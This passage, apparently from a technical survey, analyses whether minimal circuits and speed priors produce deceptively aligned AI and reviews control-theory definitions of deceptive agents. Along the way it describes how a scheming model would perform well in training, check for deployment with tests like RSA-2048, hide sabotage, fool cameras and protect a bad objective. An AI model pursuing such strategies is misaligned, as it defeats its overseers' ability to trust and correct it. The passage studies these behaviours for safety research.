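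Ties do matter when the tied circuits compute different policies. Suppose there is one parcel and the circuit has two input bits, "watched" and "daytime", each of which is 1 with probability 0.9. If the required value is 0.9, a wire from either bit reaches it without any gates. The first wire delivers only when watched, and the parcel predicate is true of it. The second delivers only in the daytime, whether or not anyone is watching, so the predicate is false of it if the comparison holds the time of day fixed. "The minimal circuit is deceptive" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which circuit is meant.

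We can repair the theorem by stating it about sets of circuits. The circuits that tie for smallest on the n tasks are exactly the ones that tie for smallest on T*. If one of them is deceptive on some task, then at least one minimal circuit for T* is deceptive. Concluding that every minimal circuit for T* is deceptive requires the stronger assumption that every tied circuit is deceptive on some task, though not necessarily the same one. The weaker version is enough to refute the claim that minimal circuits are always safe, but only the stronger version guarantees that a developer who picks a minimal circuit without knowing about the tie will get a deceptive one.

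### The same inputs and the same policy

The proof compares circuits on the n tasks with circuits on T*, so both must receive the same information. The disjoint union adds a label to every state. If only the circuits for T* received this label, they could do things that circuits for the original tasks could not. Suppose two tasks share the state "watched", but the agent should deliver the parcel in one and keep it in the other. A circuit can get both right only if it receives the label, so adding the label may change which circuits qualify, and π_learn may no longer be the smallest. The proof works if the label is an input in both cases, or if the states already identify their task. In Hubinger's classification example, the training data in each state could identify the task.

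The third hypothesis similarly concerns the policy that π_learn finds, but the last step of the proof needs C(π_learn, x), which concerns the behaviour of π_learn itself. A circuit without memory has to repeat its search in every state, and it may not find the same policy each time. Suppose it finds "deliver only when watched" in the watched state and "always deliver" in the unwatched state. It delivers in both states, so its behaviour is honest even though one of the policies it found is deceptive. If it instead finds "always deliver" when watched and "never deliver" when unwatched, neither policy is deceptive by the parcel predicate, but the circuit delivers only when watched. The hypothesis supports the last step if the search returns the same policy throughout T_bad, or if the hypothesis is stated directly about π_learn.

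### Finitely many tasks

The start distribution of T* gives each task probability 1/n, which is possible only for a finite set of tasks. For a countably infinite set, one can instead give each task T a weight w_T, with weights that sum to 1, and define p*(x) = w_T p_T(x). The derivation still holds if the sums converge, and the value on T* is the weighted average of the values on the individual tasks. The original requirement on π_learn must use the same weights. A task with a very small weight has almost no influence on which circuits qualify, but C can still be true on that task and make the whole policy deceptive.

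A circuit with k input bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ states, so no single circuit can distinguish all the states in an infinite collection. This limit matters because the case for search is easiest to make with infinitely many tasks. In the comments, Hubinger gives the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (one whose graph is shaped like a bowl), for which he would expect a procedure like gradient descent to be fastest. He thinks a large enough finite set would have the same effect. If he is right, restricting the argument to finite sets weakens it only slightly.

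### Whether the verdict survives merging

The last unstated condition concerns C. Hubinger writes C as a function of a policy and a state, but a policy on T_bad covers only the states of T_bad, whereas a policy on T* covers the states of all n tasks. Each task therefore needs its own predicate, say C_bad for T_bad and C* for T*. By hypothesis, C_bad is true at some state x, but the conclusion requires C* to be true there. The proof uses the same letter for both predicates and doesn't mention the step from C_bad to C*.

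The missing condition is that merging must not change a verdict of "deceptive". If π is a policy on T* and π_bad is the part of it that covers T_bad, then:

if C_bad(π_bad, x) is true, C*(π, x) must also be true

The theorem requires this condition only for π_learn and for one deceptive state of T_bad, but using the construction with any set of tasks requires it for all of them. The claim that any predicate could replace C is therefore slightly too broad, since the predicate must also meet this condition.

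The parcel predicate meets this condition when it compares an unwatched state with the watched state of the same round, because merging changes neither state nor the agent's actions there. It would fail the condition if it were true at an unwatched state only if the agent keeps the parcel there and delivers in every watched state of the task. Before merging, an agent that delivers on the south round only when watched is deceptive on that round. If the same agent keeps a watched parcel on the east round, perhaps because it misreads the address, it does not deliver in every watched state of T*. The verdict on the south round then changes to "not deceptive", although the agent behaves there exactly as before.

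The reduction also depends on the rule that combines the verdicts at single states. It works with Hubinger's rule, that one deceptive state is enough. It also works if only reachable states count, because dividing a positive start probability by n leaves it positive and the transitions within the task stay the same. It can fail if the rule uses a probability threshold. The wire is in its deceptive state with probability 0.3 on the south round by itself but only 0.1 in T*, so with a threshold of 0.2 it is deceptive on the south round and not on T*. Adding more harmless tasks would push the probability below any fixed positive threshold, so the theorem does not hold in general for definitions that use one.

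## The premises of the reduction and the replies to them

The proof transfers deception from a set of tasks to a single task, so it needs a set whose minimal circuit is already deceptive on some task. Hubinger expects such sets to exist because he thinks the minimal circuit for a varied enough set would learn, and that on some task it would learn a deceptive policy. Applying the result to real AI systems also requires assuming that minimal circuits resemble trained neural networks. Critics have objected to all three assumptions.

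### Whether the smallest circuit learns

A commenter under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain one. People train image recognisers because nobody knows how to write one directly, but a directly written one would be faster. Christiano expected minimal circuits to omit reasoning about whether to perform well. The same argument suggests that they would omit a search and contain its result. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the current task and run the policy stored for it.

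In the extreme case, the circuit is a lookup table, which stores an output for every input. If the task is deterministic, the table only has to store the best sequence of actions. If the task involves chance, the table may have to be exponentially larger, because it needs a response to every situation that could arise. The commenter thought that a program could then combine tables of higher-level patterns, which might be enough to avoid deception.

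Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to be small as a whole, so a huge table would not be minimal. Every gate counts towards the size, even if it is unused on most inputs. He expected the minimal circuit for a few tasks to look like a table, but a table grows with each added task, while a single learning procedure can handle them all.

To illustrate the comparison with invented sizes, suppose that a hard-coded policy takes 40 gates per task and that a learner able to handle any of the tasks takes 100. The commenter later accepted that a table could not cover an infinite set of tasks, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning. To represent this, suppose that hard-coded policies can share 25 gates and need only 15 more for each task. The comparison leaves out the gates that identify the task.

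| Number of tasks | Separate policies | Policies with shared parts | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 70 | 100 |
| 6 | 240 | 115 | 100 |

Separate policies are together smaller than the learner for two tasks but larger for three. If the policies share parts, the learner is smaller only for six or more tasks. If each task adds a fixed number of gates, the total eventually exceeds the learner's 100, but the learner may itself need more than 100 gates for a more varied set of tasks. The learner also needs training examples for each task as input, whereas a hard-coded circuit needs only a task label.

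Whether a minimal circuit runs the search also depends on how long the search takes. A circuit can imitate a program that runs for t steps with at most roughly t² gates, while a table for inputs of k bits has 2ᵏ entries. For 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million entries. A search that takes 500 steps needs at most about 250,000 gates, which is smaller than the table, but one that takes 2,000 steps may need 4 million. These estimates leave out constant factors, and smaller circuits may exist for either method. Minimal circuits would probably store answers when the search time grows exponentially with input length, and run the search when it is much faster.

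All of this depends on counting gates. An ordinary computer can store an enormous table and read only one entry, so if running time were all that mattered, a table would always beat learning. In the original discussion, the commenter first argued that minimal circuits and fastest programs are nearly the same, but later withdrew the claim. Which program is fastest also depends on the machine. Checking whether a string of length N is a run of zeros followed by equally many ones takes time proportional to N log N on a Turing machine with one tape, but only N on a machine with two. Hubinger's premise is therefore more plausible for circuits than for fast programs, although Christiano's original intuition was about speed.

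A criterion that counts both size and time could favour a mixture of stored answers and computation. Complete tables of chess endgames can fill petabytes, while a program that computes them takes up kilobytes. A program that must be both small and fast would probably store the most common endgames and compute the others when they arise. It would still contain a search, though a less general one than machine learning.

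*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) challenges the premise for modern AI systems. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. A search can replace a long policy with a short procedure for finding one, but this is an advantage only if training strongly favours short descriptions. When a network's computation and memory are fixed, whatever it uses for search could have gone towards running a better policy. Training might therefore produce a loose collection of heuristics rather than a search. The post limits this conclusion to inner search and leaves open whether other kinds of inner optimisation could arise.

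This objection is compatible with Hubinger's theorem, because he asked whether a penalty on computation could completely rule out deception, whereas the post is about what training usually produces. He also seems to use "search" more broadly, to mean any general problem-solving method. Gradient descent keeps the amount of computation fixed and tends to favour small parameter values, so the number of gates is the wrong measure for it. A similar reduction might work with the size of the parameters as the measure, but someone would still have to show that the networks with the smallest parameters perform search.

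### Whether the circuit learns a deceptive policy

A circuit that learns is harmless if it always learns honest policies. Hubinger's reason for expecting a deceptive one on some task comes from an earlier argument about simplicity:

1. Many short programs are powerful optimizers that combine a simple objective with a search able to use vast amounts of computation.
2. For a complex enough task, the simplest program that performs well is probably one of these optimizers.
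3. Many of them would benefit from being selected, for example because they could defect later, so they would perform well in training.
4. Most possible objectives, and especially the very simple ones, differ from what the developers want.

The simplest successful program is therefore unlikely to be aligned, so the learner inside a minimal circuit may find a deceptive program if it prefers simple ones. Hubinger suggests that it would prefer them if simple patterns are more common than complicated ones in real-world data, because a fast learner would then have to favour simple explanations.

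The argument does not establish how often any of this would happen, and its central term, simplicity, is unclear. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), complains that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. On that definition, the first step is weaker when applied to a search inside a circuit, because it relies on programs with access to vast amounts of computation. Any policy that π_learn runs must fit within the gates of π_learn, so a short program that needs a long time to work out its best strategy may be unable to finish.

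The premise holds if there is even one bad task, and one is easy to find among tasks that require deception. The smallest circuit that plays poker well may bluff, but this is not evidence about whether minimal circuits deceive when honesty would work just as well. A related example appeared in the discussion of Christiano's original question. Suppose a developer trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so in the early ones it imitates a player against whom the best response is easy to exploit later. The minimal circuit that predicts these moves may contain a copy of the opponent's strategy, and the developer wins during training but loses afterwards.

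In that example, the deception was already in the data before anyone looked for a small circuit. In 2021, Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question, but asked whether the search for minimal circuits was itself responsible for deception or only "an innocent bystander". In the reduction, the deceptive policy comes from the search inside π_learn, which need not look for small circuits. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the outer preference for small circuits causes the deception.

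The preference for small circuits can still be to blame for some predicates, since the wire in the delivery rounds beats an honest circuit only by saving one gate. But the wire does no planning, so it is no evidence that small circuits tend to contain the kind of reasoning that worried Christiano. If the outer search never adds such reasoning, there may be a way to use that search safely, provided that any searches inside the circuit never add it either.

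### From minimal circuits to trained networks

Hubinger studied minimal circuits to learn what happens in the limit of perfect capabilities. Experiments on current models can miss problems that appear only in much more capable ones. But a result about the limit may not hold for less capable models, and Hubinger notes that his example does not straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning systems.

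Hubinger does give a reason to think that networks could learn to learn without anyone intending it. He cites a 2019 argument by Ortega and colleagues that this can happen when a model has limited capacity and all its data come from a single source. A commenter replied that their proof concerns when training on one source is equivalent to training on several, and does not show that the trained model runs a search. Hubinger agreed about the proof, but took its broader lesson to be that a model can acquire a learning algorithm from a task that does not explicitly require one. He counts a learning algorithm as a kind of search.

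A more basic objection came up in a 2024 debate between Hubinger and a critic of arguments for deceptive alignment. The critic pointed out that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than choosing among programs or circuits of different sizes. The critic concluded that priors over programs and circuits were irrelevant to neural networks. Hubinger answered that one could easily restrict such analyses to algorithms of a fixed size. The critic then asked how a prior based on circuit size could distinguish between circuits of the same size.

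Networks of the same size can compute functions of very different complexity, which partly answers the objection. For example, a network with a billion parameters can compute the wire's policy, whose smallest circuit has no gates. A prior could therefore depend on the size of the smallest circuit for the function a network computes, rather than on the size of the network. But the critic's main point still stands, because this doesn't show that gradient descent favors functions with smaller circuits. Training is also unlikely to find the true minimum in general, because a fast general method for finding the size of the smallest circuit would break private-key cryptography, which most cryptographers believe is secure.

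In the same debate, Hubinger said he had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, but no longer did. He thought a prior that would reasonably rule it out was far out of reach, and was more hopeful about experiments. He mentioned *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and then tested whether safety training removed the behaviour.

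#### The case for combining speed and simplicity

Other researchers still hope to exploit the extra computation that deception takes, as *Deception I ain’t got time for that* (2022) proposes. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) describes a similar hope that Christiano and his co-authors had for getting an AI system to report what it knows. A system could answer a question by working out what a human would believe, or by translating its own knowledge into words. The first method simulates a whole network of human beliefs for every question, while the second only looks up the answer. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out that, with a clever dataset, this saving in computation would be enough for training to produce the honest method.

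*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the case in more detail by comparing three programs. The honest program stores an objective close to the one that training rewards, and pursues it. The reasoning deceiver stores only a simple objective of its own, and works out in each episode that it should perform well now to pursue that objective later. The checking deceiver stores both objectives and a test for whether training has ended, such as looking for the factors of RSA-2048.

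The checking deceiver stores more than the honest program and does more work, so it does worse on both criteria. The reasoning deceiver stores less than the honest program but takes longer. Whether it does better overall depends on how many bits of description the prior treats as equivalent to one step of computation. The table uses invented numbers and omits everything the three programs share.

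| Program | Extra bits | Extra steps | Total cost at 0.01 bits per step | Total cost at 0.1 bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Reasoning deceiver | 5 | 1,000 | 15 | 105 |
| Checking deceiver | 65 | 20 | 65.2 | 67 |

The reasoning deceiver has the lowest score when each step counts for 0.01 bits, and the honest program has the lowest once a step counts for more than 0.045 bits. The post's guess is that storing a useful fact usually adds less to the score than deriving it again each time. As evidence, it cites chess programs, which need exponentially more computation to make up for a few years of better stored heuristics by searching longer. It also proposes a training method in which developers allow very little computing time per action at first, and increase it only until the model performs well. A deceiver has to both solve the task and plan its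 deception, so any time limit long enough for the deceiver is also long enough for the honest program.

Such a limit may be too loose on easy inputs. If the hardest inputs require 1,000 steps and the easiest only 10, a limit of 1,000 leaves 990 spare steps on the easiest, which the model could use to plan its deception. Penalising the average number of steps would fix this, but too strong a penalty could produce a model that has only memorised its training data.

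Hubinger also raised an objection based on double descent, in which performance on new data first improves as models grow, then gets worse, then improves again. Performance is worst near the size at which a model first fits its training data perfectly. If smaller models count as faster, choosing the fastest model that fits the data means choosing one near this size. One reply is that the number of layers may be a better measure of speed than total size. Another, which Carlsmith credits to Rohin Shah, is that current models do not fit their training data completely.

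The argument also does not cover some forms of deception. A commenter described an agent trained to guard diamonds, whose trainer judges its work through cameras. The agent may learn to fool the cameras, and a preference for speed gives no assurance against this. The post's author agreed, because the argument covers only models that secretly pursue an unrelated objective. The argument also does not cover a model that acquires a bad objective early in training and later acts to protect it. If a model can remember its conclusions from one episode to the next, it can work out its strategy once and spread that computation over all later episodes.

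#### How much the extra reasoning costs

Carlsmith describes several kinds of extra work that deception requires. A "schemer", his term for a model that performs well in training to gain power later, first has to work out that performing well would help. It then has to keep checking whether it is time to act, which may be difficult if developers set traps that look like real opportunities. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence and keep its stories consistent.

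Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of only the extra computation a schemer needs to decide to perform well. He supposes that a network without loops has 1,000 layers and can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the decision takes 10 steps and the network can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. A schemer may save parameters by having a simpler goal. But a capable model already represents concepts such as honesty for other purposes, and Carlsmith estimates that pointing to one as a goal takes at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. On these estimates, the share of computation used is about a thousand times the share of parameters saved.

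The comparison favours honest models only if a given percentage of computation matters roughly as much in training as the same percentage of parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A deceptive model's disadvantage would be smaller if it could make its decision while working on the task, or store the decision in memory. But a stored decision takes up space, and training might preserve the habit of performing well while removing the goal that led to it. The estimate also does not apply directly to models that feed their outputs back into themselves before answering.

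Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage schemers face from extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals, but that both effects may be too small to matter. Training would have to be sensitive to a difference of 0.1 per cent, when choices such as when to stop training could easily have a larger effect. Developers can make deception more difficult by limiting the time a model has to think, or by making their traps harder to recognise. If they restrict computation too much, however, they get a less capable model. Hubinger expects the opposite trend, because larger networks provide more computation and so make it easier for training to select simple algorithms that run for a long time.

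### Making inner searches inherit the guarantee

If the preference for small circuits also applied to every search inside a circuit, Hubinger's counterexample would fail, because π_learn would search only for small policies. Hubinger calls the problem of extending the preference to these inner searches "forwarding the guarantee". A solution would be a training process that leads models to use the same process whenever they train something themselves.

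One might hope that the outer penalty would be enough. If gradient descent penalises running time and can modify the learner inside a network, it might make the learner's results faster too. The difficulty is that most of the time goes into the search. Suppose that the learner tries n policies, and for each one spends m steps generating it, f steps running it on test data and l steps scoring the result. It then runs the chosen policy on the real input, which takes f* steps. The total is

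n(m + f + l) + f*

With n = 1,000, m = 1, f = 10, l = 1 and f* = 10, the total is 12,010 steps. Suppose a 5-step policy exists, but the learner would have to try 2,000 candidates to find it. The final run would be 5 steps shorter, but the search would take about 12,000 steps longer. A penalty on total time therefore rewards the learner for stopping at the first adequate policy.

#### Christiano's safe search

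In 2021, Christiano suggested that the people who evaluate a model could supply the missing pressure. He supposed that developers had found a search method that penalises computation, performs competitively and never produces deception, and that they used it to produce a model M. M might then run an unsafe search of its own.

For example, suppose M has to predict whether a dam will last fifty years. It could use an unsafe search to find a model X that fits the records of other dams, and report X's prediction. The evaluators cannot wait fifty years, so their best evidence is that X fits the records. But M could also have used a safe search to find a model X* that fits them equally well. If the evaluators understand why safe search is more reliable, they will trust X* more whenever the two models disagree. They will then score M in a way that encourages it to use the safe method, as its developers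 did.

The proposal assumes that a competitive safe search exists, which nobody has shown. The evaluators must also be able to find out how M produced its prediction, or they cannot reward the safer method. Christiano said it was "totally unclear" whether penalties on computation could apply at every level in this way, but he thought the idea plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not put researchers off such penalties.

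#### Attempts in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Hubinger supervised a research project to find a preference that inner searches would inherit automatically. The researchers tried several approaches, and almost none worked.

One approach was to study dovetailing, a very simple search that runs many programs in parallel. In each round, the search adds the next program from a list ordered from shortest to longest, then runs every program added so far for one more step. It stops when a program solves the problem. Suppose the 4th program would take 20 steps to solve it and the 12th would take 5. The 4th starts in round 4 and would finish in round 23, but the 12th starts in round 12 and finishes in round 16, so the search returns the 12th. Dovetailing therefore favours programs that are short and fast. The balance between shortness and speed depends on how many programs the search adds per round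 relative to how many steps it runs.

The project looked for a balance of speed and simplicity that would reproduce itself, meaning that if developers used it to select a dovetailing search, that search should use the same balance internally. But the length of a dovetailing program changes erratically with the ratio it uses. By the project's formula, storing the ratio 1/2 takes about 1 bit and storing 49/100 takes about 12, although the two searches behave almost identically. The running time also depends on where the successful programs are on the list. The balance could therefore jump unpredictably from one level of search to the next. Dovetailing is also slow, so a strong preference for speed would probably select another kind of search, to which this analysis would not apply.

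Another approach allowed only tree-shaped circuits, in which the output of each gate goes to at most one other gate. The idea was that such circuits could not share parts between tasks. The smallest tree for a set of tasks would then contain the smallest tree for each task, since replacing any larger part with a smaller one would shrink the whole.

This argument was only a sketch, and the delivery rounds give a reason to doubt it. The tree "Watched OR first round bit" has a single gate but handles all three rounds, and no part of it is specific to the south round. Trees can therefore share gates between tasks if those gates take the task label as input.

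Tree-shaped circuits are also very inefficient, because they have to recompute an intermediate result each time they use it. For example, a circuit that tests whether an odd number of its input bits are 1 can be built from copies of the four-gate circuit for "exactly one of x and y is 1". For 64 bits, an ordinary circuit built this way takes 63 copies, or 252 gates. The corresponding tree takes 5,460 gates, because each copy uses both of its inputs twice. The project's author expected the restriction to trees to make models uncompetitive and more like lookup tables, which would probably prevent them from generalising.

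Another proposal was to penalize the search less, so that the final policy accounted for most of the penalty. Developers would give the model a tool that tests any program on a set of examples and returns the average score, and the penalty would count only a small fraction of the tool's running time. In the earlier example, if testing the 1,000 candidates counted for almost nothing, the penalty would exclude most of the 12,010 steps. But generating the candidates would still take 1,000 steps, compared with 10 for the final run, so the model would do best to choose policies that are quick to generate. This is closer to preferring simple policies than fast ones. The model might also run other calculations through the tool to avoid the penalty on them, and developers would have to provide suitable test examples for subtasks they might not be able to identify.

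The project also considered having the model write out the program it finds, so that developers could penalise that program's running time directly. If the model receives the input first, it can solve the problem itself and write a program that only prints the answer. Without the input, it can't choose a program to suit the problem.

A separate proposal later in 2022 was to measure the final program's running time indirectly. Developers would repeatedly retrain a copy of the model under shorter time limits until it gave the answer it had reached just before starting the final program. They would then penalise the difference in running time. Each calculation of the penalty requires several extra training runs. The method also assumes that the model tries programs one after another and that retraining does not change their order. The proposal's author offered it only as an example of how a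 solution might be possible in principle.

It is uncertain whether a preference that reproduces itself even exists. A slight change in the outer preference can make a completely different search the best one, and so change the inner preference abruptly. The most familiar fixed-point existence theorems do not apply to a relationship with such jumps.

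## Definitions from control theory, by what an observer infers

Hubinger's reduction leaves the content of the predicate C open. Definitions from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, could supply it. Control theorists who study deception mostly want to design agents that deceive, such as a delivery drone that hides its destination from thieves or a convoy that conceals its route. To design such behaviour they first have to define it, which they do by what an observer infers from the agent's movements. Some definitions concern the observer's beliefs about the agent's goal. Others apply when the observer already expects a particular policy, and measure how far the agent departs from it.

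### Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, start from an ordinary task with a reward R(s, a, t) for taking action a in state s at time t. They add an observer, who holds a belief B at each moment. The belief can concern anything about the agent that matters to the observer, such as its destination or its next action. They then replace R with a belief-induced reward:

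L(s, B, a, t)

The reward for an action in a given state can now depend on what the observer believes. The best policy maximises the expected sum of L over time.

The observer in this framework takes no actions. Its belief changes by a fixed rule in response to what the agent does, and affects the agent only through L. If the rule uses only the current state, belief and action, then all pairs (s, B) of a state and a belief form the state space of a larger MDP. The best policy may choose different actions in the same state s if the observer's belief differs. C(π, x) previously had no input for the person deceived, but each state x in the larger MDP includes that person's belief, so C can use it without changing form.

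Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of the agent's knowledge of L, or of how the observer's belief changes, to choose a better policy. An agent that ignores the observer and maximises R is not deceptive by this definition, even if the observer draws a wrong conclusion.

#### Robbers and banks

In the main example, robbers on a grid want to reach one of three banks. The police know the three candidates but not which one is the target, and B is the bank they currently suspect. For each step at the target, the robbers get a reward of 10 if the police suspect another bank and -10 if the police suspect the target. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

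At each step, the police keep their belief with probability 1 − p, where p = 0.1. With probability p, they suspect a bank that the robbers' last move brought closer, or the one where the robbers now stand. If several banks qualify, each is equally likely.

Without the police, the robbers would do best to take the shortest path to the target and stay there. Against these police, that policy is the worst possible in the long run, because the police eventually identify the target and the average reward per step tends to −10. The best policy for L earns about 3.9 per step. Under it, the robbers stay at the target until the police identify it, lose 10 once, and then walk towards another bank until the police suspect that one, before returning to the target.

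While the robbers are at the target, the police catch on with probability 0.1 per step, so they take 10 steps on average to do so. A visit therefore earns a little under 10 × 10 − 10 = 90. For the average to be 3.9 per step, a full cycle must last roughly a little over 20 steps, about half of them spent away from the target.

Constraints on movement can reduce the reward from deception. When Ornik and Topcu barred the robbers from entering either of the other two banks, the average reward fell sharply because the robbers found it harder to pretend. Barring them from only one of those banks made almost no difference, since they could still use the other.

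The belief can also be about the agent's position, as in another example where the observer knows the goal but may not know where the agent is. The agent earns more the closer it is to the goal, but earns nothing while the observer's estimate of its position is within one tile of the truth. Using camouflage reduces its reward by 5 per step, and the observer sees through it with probability 0.1. The best policy is to hide at the goal until discovered, walk away in full view, and sneak back.

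#### What the definition includes and leaves out

This definition does not require anyone to hold a false belief. Suppose a guard opens a gate only for couriers who seem to be heading for the hospital. A courier who is going there takes a conspicuously direct route because it knows how the guard thinks. The courier meets the definition because it exploits the guard's belief to earn more, even though it has only made the guard more confident of the truth. Definitions based on false belief exclude such cases.

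The definition excludes D, the agent that delivers only when watched. In the delivery example, each action earns the same reward whatever the supervisor believes, so the agent has no belief to exploit. It would have one if keeping a parcel benefited the agent only while the supervisor trusted it.

Another difficulty is that exploitation concerns how someone chose a policy. Suppose two drivers take the same detour, one to mislead the police and the other because of an old map. No predicate on policies and states can distinguish them, because their behaviour is the same. To get such a predicate from this framework, one has to score the beliefs that a policy produces.

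### Scoring the belief

Lewis and Miller (2023) write in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* that applying the framework requires a model of the observer's beliefs, a score for how deceptive each belief is, and a way to weigh this score against ordinary reward. The definitions that followed Ornik and Topcu's differ mainly in the score.

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, consider an observer who watches an agent approach one of several possible goals. The observer starts with a probability Pr(G) for each goal G and expects the agent to keep some cost low, such as distance. A parameter α describes how much inefficiency the observer expects. If costs are measured in units of α, then after the agent has gone from s₁ to s the observer's probability for G is approximately proportional to

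Pr(G) × exp(V_G(s) − V_G(s₁))

Here V_G(s) is roughly minus the cost of getting from s to G, so the observer favours goals that the agent has come closer to. Savas and colleagues then define two ways to deceive such an observer about the true goal, G*. Each has a cost that the agent tries to keep low at every step before it reaches a goal:

- **Exaggeration:** 1 + Pr(G*) − (the highest probability of any false goal)
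- **Ambiguity:** the sum of |Pr(G) − Pr(G′)| over all ordered pairs of goals

An agent that exaggerates makes the observer confident of a false goal, while an ambiguous agent makes all the goals look equally likely to the observer. Both agents must still reach the true goal, G*, with the highest possible probability.

To see how the costs differ, suppose two depots are each 10 blocks from the start, one 5 blocks north and 5 west, the other 5 north and 5 east. The agent is going to the western depot, the observer initially considers both equally likely, and each block costs 1. If the agent walks three blocks north, it is 7 blocks from both depots, and the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. The exaggeration cost is 1 and the ambiguity cost is 0. If the agent instead walks two blocks north and one east, it is 9 blocks from the true depot and 7 from the false one. The observer's probability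 for the true depot is e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or about 0.12. The exaggeration cost falls to 0.24, but the ambiguity cost rises to 1.52.

Now suppose the observer expects a much less efficient agent, so that each block costs only 0.1 in units of α. The step east lowers the probability of the true depot only to 0.45, and the exaggeration cost is 0.90. An observer who expects completely random movement learns nothing from the agent's path, so no path can mislead them. In the simulations by Savas and colleagues, the agent stopped pretending and took a shortest path when α was high. Whether a route deceives anyone therefore depends on the observer's expectations as well as the route.

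Some evidence suggests that this model of an observer resembles real people, at least on small maps. Savas and colleagues showed 320 people part of a path and asked them to guess the destination. The exaggerated paths led to ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path. Pretending also takes time, so on a map of Manhattan, an agent that had to arrive within 30 minutes with probability 0.8 took a shortest route, but one with 40 minutes first headed towards a false destination.

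#### Hiding the truth and suggesting something false

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, follow the military strategists Bell and Whaley in distinguishing dissimulation (hiding the truth) from simulation (showing something false). The observer knows a set of candidate reward functions and tries to work out which one the agent is following. A common measure of dissimulation is the entropy of the observer's probabilities, −Σ P log₂ P, which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. The score for simulation is the probability of the most likely false candidate minus the probability of the true one, averaged over the steps of the path. At a single step, this difference is 1 minus the exaggeration cost.

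The table applies these measures to one true and two false candidates.

| Observer's probabilities (true, false, false) | Entropy | Ambiguity cost | Simulation score | Exaggeration cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy and ambiguity measure the observer's uncertainty, so they have the same values whether the observer is certain of the truth or completely fooled. Neither can therefore be a test for false belief. The simulation score and the exaggeration cost do distinguish the two cases.

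Liu and colleagues suggest combining a deception score d with the ordinary reward r in a weighted sum:

L = (1 − ω) r + ω d

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much deception matters. The experiments show why ω is hard to choose. In path-planning tasks and the game Pac-Man, the simulation score averaged −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for an ambiguous one and −0.009 for one that often behaved irrationally on purpose. Even the irrational agent only made the true reward function seem about as likely as the most likely alternative, and its path was sometimes more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

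Liu and colleagues also tested their agents on 69 people, after warning them that an agent might try to hide its destination. Early in the paths, these people on average thought a false destination was more likely than the true one even when the agent was honest, presumably because they expected a trick. A test based only on the observer's belief would therefore have classified the honest agent as deceptive.

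#### Diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, use three definitions from earlier work that give a yes-or-no answer. The observer applies inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, and concludes that the states with the highest rewards are the agent's goals. A policy is

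- **diversionary deceptive** if the observer's conclusion about the goal states is wrong in any way;
- **targeted deceptive** if the observer concludes that the goals are a particular false set, chosen in advance;
- **equivocal deceptive** if the observer concludes that the true set and a chosen false set are equally likely to explain the behaviour.

Every targeted deceptive policy is also diversionary deceptive. An equivocal policy need not make the observer believe anything false, because the observer still considers the truth as likely as the alternative.

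Kim and colleagues tested the definitions on a simulated network of five computers. In one version, one machine is real and four are decoys, and the observer tries to identify the real one to attack it. A parameter β sets how much weight the policy gives to deception. The table shows how often an observer using a neural network identified the real machine when the policy aimed at diversionary deception.

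| Weight on deception, β | Correct identifications in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 42 |
| 1 | 22 |

A higher weight did not always deceive the observer more often. At β = 0.9, the observer was right 42 times, compared with 20 for random guessing. This may be because the method pushes the agent's behaviour away from the best non-deceptive policy without calculating what the observer will conclude. The result also shows that a yes-or-no definition can give different answers on different runs, so a developer would have to decide how often the observer must be wrong.

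All three kinds of deception left the system with at least 98 per cent of the reward it could have earned without deceiving. This low price may partly reflect the set-up, because each decoy's rewards were only 1 per cent of the real machine's, so the decoys could change their behaviour cheaply. Kim and colleagues also proved limits on the loss, which grow in proportion to β. For equivocal deception, the fraction of reward lost is at most

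(β / R*) × (visits to true goals − visits to decoy goals)²

R* is the highest reward possible without deception, and the visits are the expected number under the best non-deceptive policy, with later visits counting less. If that policy already visits both sets equally often, the agent loses no reward by deceiving. The theorems limit only how much reward the agent loses and do not guarantee that the observer will be fooled.

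Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, object that earlier methods assume a passive observer, who cannot interfere with the agent's surroundings. In their model the observer can intervene, for example by blocking roads or making them slower. They therefore score a path by the value of its information to the observer, meaning how much that information helps the observer choose an effective intervention. On this measure a false belief matters only if it leads to a worse decision. If the police have one roadblock and would put it on the same bridge whichever bank they suspected, changing their suspicion would not help the robbers.

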